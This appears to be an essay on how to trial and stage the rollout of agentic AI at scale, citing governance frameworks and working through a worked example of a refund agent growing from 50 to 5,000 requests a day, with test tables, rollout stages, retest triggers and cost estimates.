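Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends testing "at scale", which here means repeating tests many times on varied data to find rare behaviour, not load testing. IMDA also recommends realistic test environments, tests of several agents together, and a gradual rollout. It suggests staging the rollout by users, tools or connected systems, but not by volume, even though it lists overwhelming other systems with requests among the possible harms.

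IMDA updated the framework in May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version recommends a managed process for changes, because small ones can have larger effects in complex systems. It also suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. More detailed guidance may follow. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA was developing separate guidelines for testing agents when the framework launched.

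In May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. It also recommends chaos testing (a form of fault injection), rate limits and rehearsed incident response. In one of its scenarios, agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until they strain the system's resources, but the guidance doesn't call for a load test that would expose this failure of scale.

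They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. An organisation that follows this advice could let an agent pay refunds on its own only if it can keep each refund and the total small enough to count as low-risk. In December, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reported Canada's newest recommendations, which similarly concern restricting agents' access and limiting the damage they can do.

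In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) comes closer to the problem of scale. It covers whether a system withstands real workloads and warns that too many false alarms can overload the people who review the system's output. But it defines its three levels of autonomy in words, and a hospital would have to turn them into tests.

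### What a trial must contain

A company that adopts any of these schemes has to add its own tests of scale. A trial justifies promotion if the tester can confirm all of the following.

1. The agent has passed a test of every row in the coverage table, at the highest value expected in full use plus a margin. A margin of 25% is a reasonable start, and a poor forecast needs more. At least one test has combined the high values that will occur together.
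2. The agent still follows its standing rules after as many compactions as its longest task will cause.
3. When tools fail, reply late or lose a reply, the agent neither repeats an action nor falsely reports success.
4. Somebody who didn't build the system has stopped the agents at full speed, and the tester has measured how long it took.
5. The final version has completed enough independent runs to support the failure rate that the company says it can accept. Runs above a threshold have their own count.
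6. The company wrote down its pass and fail rules, and who decides, before the first run.

The promotion covers only the conditions tested, and the harness has to enforce that limit. If the agent fails under one condition, the company can often still promote it for the others. For example, an agent that fails only on very long conversations can handle shorter ones while people take the rest.

### A refund agent going from 50 to 5,000 requests a day

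Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads refund requests, looks up the orders and either pays, refuses or passes the case to a person. It has handled 50 requests a day without trouble, and the shop now wants it to handle all 5,000. About 60% of requests end in a refund, and the average refund is $40. The agent needs a person's approval for refunds above $100. It opens a new session for each customer, and the harness compacts the context at 150,000 tokens.

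The shop first estimates its busiest conditions and adds 25%.

| Variable | First trial | Expected maximum | Test level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 50 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests in the busiest minute | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Requests in progress, at three minutes each | 3 | 120 | 150 |
| Tokens in one conversation | 30,000 | 240,000 | 300,000 |
| Compactions in one conversation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
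| Refunds paid a day | $1,200 | $192,000 | $240,000 |
| Cases passed to people a day | 2 | 320 | 400 |

The shop then decides that it can accept fewer than 1% wrong decisions and fewer than one serious violation in 1,000 requests. A serious violation is a refund that is paid twice, goes to the wrong account, or exceeds $100 without approval. All tests use copies of real data and the payment provider's test mode.

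| Test | Size | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past requests | 3,000 requests from different customers | At most 20 wrong decisions and no serious violations |
| Long disputes | The 300 longest from the past year, some extended to 300,000 tokens | No broken standing rules |
| Ramp | 1, 10, 50, 100 and 150 requests in progress, 30 minutes each | No serious violations, and no fall in correct decisions per minute |
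| Soak | 10,000 requests a day for three days, with faults in 5% of tool calls | No serious violations or false reports, and no steady rise in errors |
| Stop | 150 requests in progress | Last payment within two minutes of the alarm |
| Reviewers | 100 planted errors among the cases passed to people | At least 80 caught |

The replay allows up to 20 errors in 3,000 decisions. At 20 errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about nine times in ten but would almost never get all 3,000 right, so requiring a perfect score would be unrealistic.

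For the long disputes, the tester inserts a rule that a customer might give. Early in the conversation, the customer asks for a replacement and says not to send a refund. After compaction, the customer asks the agent to sort it out today. An agent that has lost the rule may well pay a refund. If the agent being tested breaks no rules in 300 long disputes, the upper bound on its failure rate in such disputes is 1%.

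Suppose the agent passes the replay and the long disputes but fails the ramp. With 50 requests in progress, it pays about 300 refunds in half an hour, none of them twice. With 100 in progress, it pays about 600 refunds in the same time, 30 of them twice.

According to the logs, the payment system had started taking more than 30 seconds to reply, longer than the tool's timeout. When a call timed out, the model wrote a new one. The harness gave the new call a new idempotency key, so the payment provider treated it as a separate refund. The first trial never had more than three requests in progress, so it probably would not have revealed this even if it had lasted a year.

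The shop could limit the agent to 50 requests at a time, since few customers would mind waiting an hour for a refund, but it also fixes the fault because the payment provider might be just as slow when traffic is low. The harness now builds the key from the order number and the returned items, so every attempt at the same refund has the same key. Before a second attempt, it also checks with the provider whether the first one went through. The tester adds 50 customers who return a second item from the same order, because a badly designed key would block their legitimate refunds.

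The shop then repeats the ramp and pays 3,000 refunds with 150 requests in progress. This takes about 100 minutes, split over five sessions because timeouts tend to come in groups. If no customer gets paid twice, the rate of double payments at that load is probably below 0.1%.

The shop also reruns the soak and stop tests, which depend on the changed code, but it may not have to redo the replay. A program compares the text that the harness sends to the model before and after the fix. If the text is identical up to the first refund call, the fix can't have affected the decisions, and the 3,000 results are still valid.

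The release has the following stages.

| Stage | Requests a day | Length | Daily cap on refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 5,000, with no payments | 3 days, alongside the other tests | $0 |
| First live stage | 500 | 10 days | $18,000 |
| Second live stage | 2,000 | 7 days | $72,000 |
| Full use | 5,000, and never more than 10,000 | Until something reopens the trial | $240,000 |

Five hundred requests spread over a day would put little load on the system, so the harness collects them and releases them at 40 a minute. This keeps 120 requests in progress, the same as the peak at full use, for about ten minutes. A failure at that load can affect at most 500 customers.

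Any serious violation sends the agent back to acting with approval. Auditors also check 1,000 random decisions in each live stage, and ten or more errors stop the release. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail this check about 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would almost always fail.

If everything goes well, the two live stages produce about 11,400 refunds without a double payment. The true rate could still be one in 3,800, which would mean five or six double payments a week in full use. The shop therefore keeps running a program that compares each day's payments with its orders.

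After promotion, the agent may handle up to 10,000 requests a day and 50 a minute, with no more than 150 in progress at once. The harness holds requests above these limits until there is room, and passes conversations of more than 300,000 tokens to a person. The $100 limit stays because none of the tests gave the agent a reason to pay more than that on its own.

### What reopens the trial

Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports that technology leaders now advise retesting agents when their models change. AWS goes further and retests after every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions. Its retests include attempts to manipulate the agent, and a single unauthorised tool call during these attempts blocks the new version.

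Repeating the whole trial after every change would be wasteful. The shop can work out which results a change could affect and repeat those.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replay, long disputes, load and faults, then the live stages | Tests of the payment limits and keys, which don't depend on the model |
| New harness version | Long disputes, load, faults and the stop | The replay, if the model receives the same text as before |
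| New tool or permission | Replay, with requests that tempt the agent to misuse it; faults in that tool; the stop | Capacity of the other tools, if the agent uses them as before |
| Changed summary prompt | All conversations long enough to cause compaction | Results for shorter conversations |
| Use beyond the envelope | Every row that grows, plus one combined test | All results within the old envelope |
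| New kind of request, such as subscriptions | Replay of that kind, then a small live stage | Results for the old kinds |

A new model version needs the most work because it can change how the agent decides, how fast it works and how it reacts to errors. The shop can keep using the old version during the tests if the provider still offers it. It can also reuse the copied data, the planted errors and the answer key, so the second trial should take much less work than the first.

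Some changes happen without notice, for example when the payment provider shortens a timeout or the model's provider updates it under the same name. To detect them, the shop can run the same 200 past requests every night. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% will usually get about one wrong, so eight errors would be a clear sign that something has changed. The shop should also look for gradual change in incoming requests. Baqar and colleagues warn that an agent's performance can drift within months as the services and traffic around it change.

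### Whether the trial is worth its cost

One objection is that such a trial costs more than it saves. Suppose the shop spends $5,000 on model use and $20,000 on staff time, mostly to build the copy of its systems. Delaying full use would cost more. If the agent saves two minutes of work per request, at $24 an hour, full use would save $4,000 a day. Two weeks of tests and 17 days of partial release would give up the equivalent of 27 days of those savings, or about $109,000, bringing the trial's total cost to about $134,000.

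The failure the trial found would have cost less than the trial itself. If the shop had one hour a day with 100 requests in progress, it would have paid 60 customers twice, losing $2,400 a day. The loss would have reached $72,000 by the end of the month, when its accountants compared payments with orders. On these figures, preventing the double payments alone doesn't justify the trial.

But the shop didn't know in advance which failure it would find, and others could have been worse. An agent that started approving every request might pay out the full $240,000 cap in a day. If *p* is the chance that the trial prevents a loss *L*, and *C* is its cost, the trial pays for itself when

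*pL* > *C*

With *L* = $240,000, the complete plan pays for itself only if *p* is above 56%, and a *p* that high is hard to believe for most agents. Without the delay, the tests cost $25,000 and pay for themselves if *p* is above about 10%. The objection is therefore much stronger against long delays than against large tests. Once the copy existed, the ramp that revealed the double payments took two and a half hours and cost about $300 in model use.

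The shop can reduce the delay by making mistakes reversible. If the harness holds refunds overnight, a program can look for duplicates and unusual totals before any money moves. The shop could then reasonably skip the stage with 500 requests a day and save about $36,000. Skipping it wouldn't be reasonable for an action the shop can't delay or undo.

Survey data suggest that ordinary pre-release tests miss many failures. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that run such tests had, in the past year, released an agent or another language-model feature that passed and later failed. In the October survey, about half of the failures that testing missed reached customers. The figures don't show how many of those failures depended on scale or whether a larger trial would have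 caught them.

For some agents, a short trial is enough. Suppose the shop wants another agent to sort a month's 150,000 refund requests by reason, for an internal report. The agent has read-only access to a copy of the data and can't contact anyone. In an afternoon, an employee checks 30 labels by hand, runs the agent once on the whole month, and has a program count the requests without a label. Even if all 30 labels are right, up to 10% of the rest could be wrong, but the worst result would be a misleading chart that the shop can correct. Sure also accepts lighter evidence for an agent that summarises public information than for one that can start refunds. The short trial would no longer be enough if the shop began using the labels to cut off suppliers automatically.
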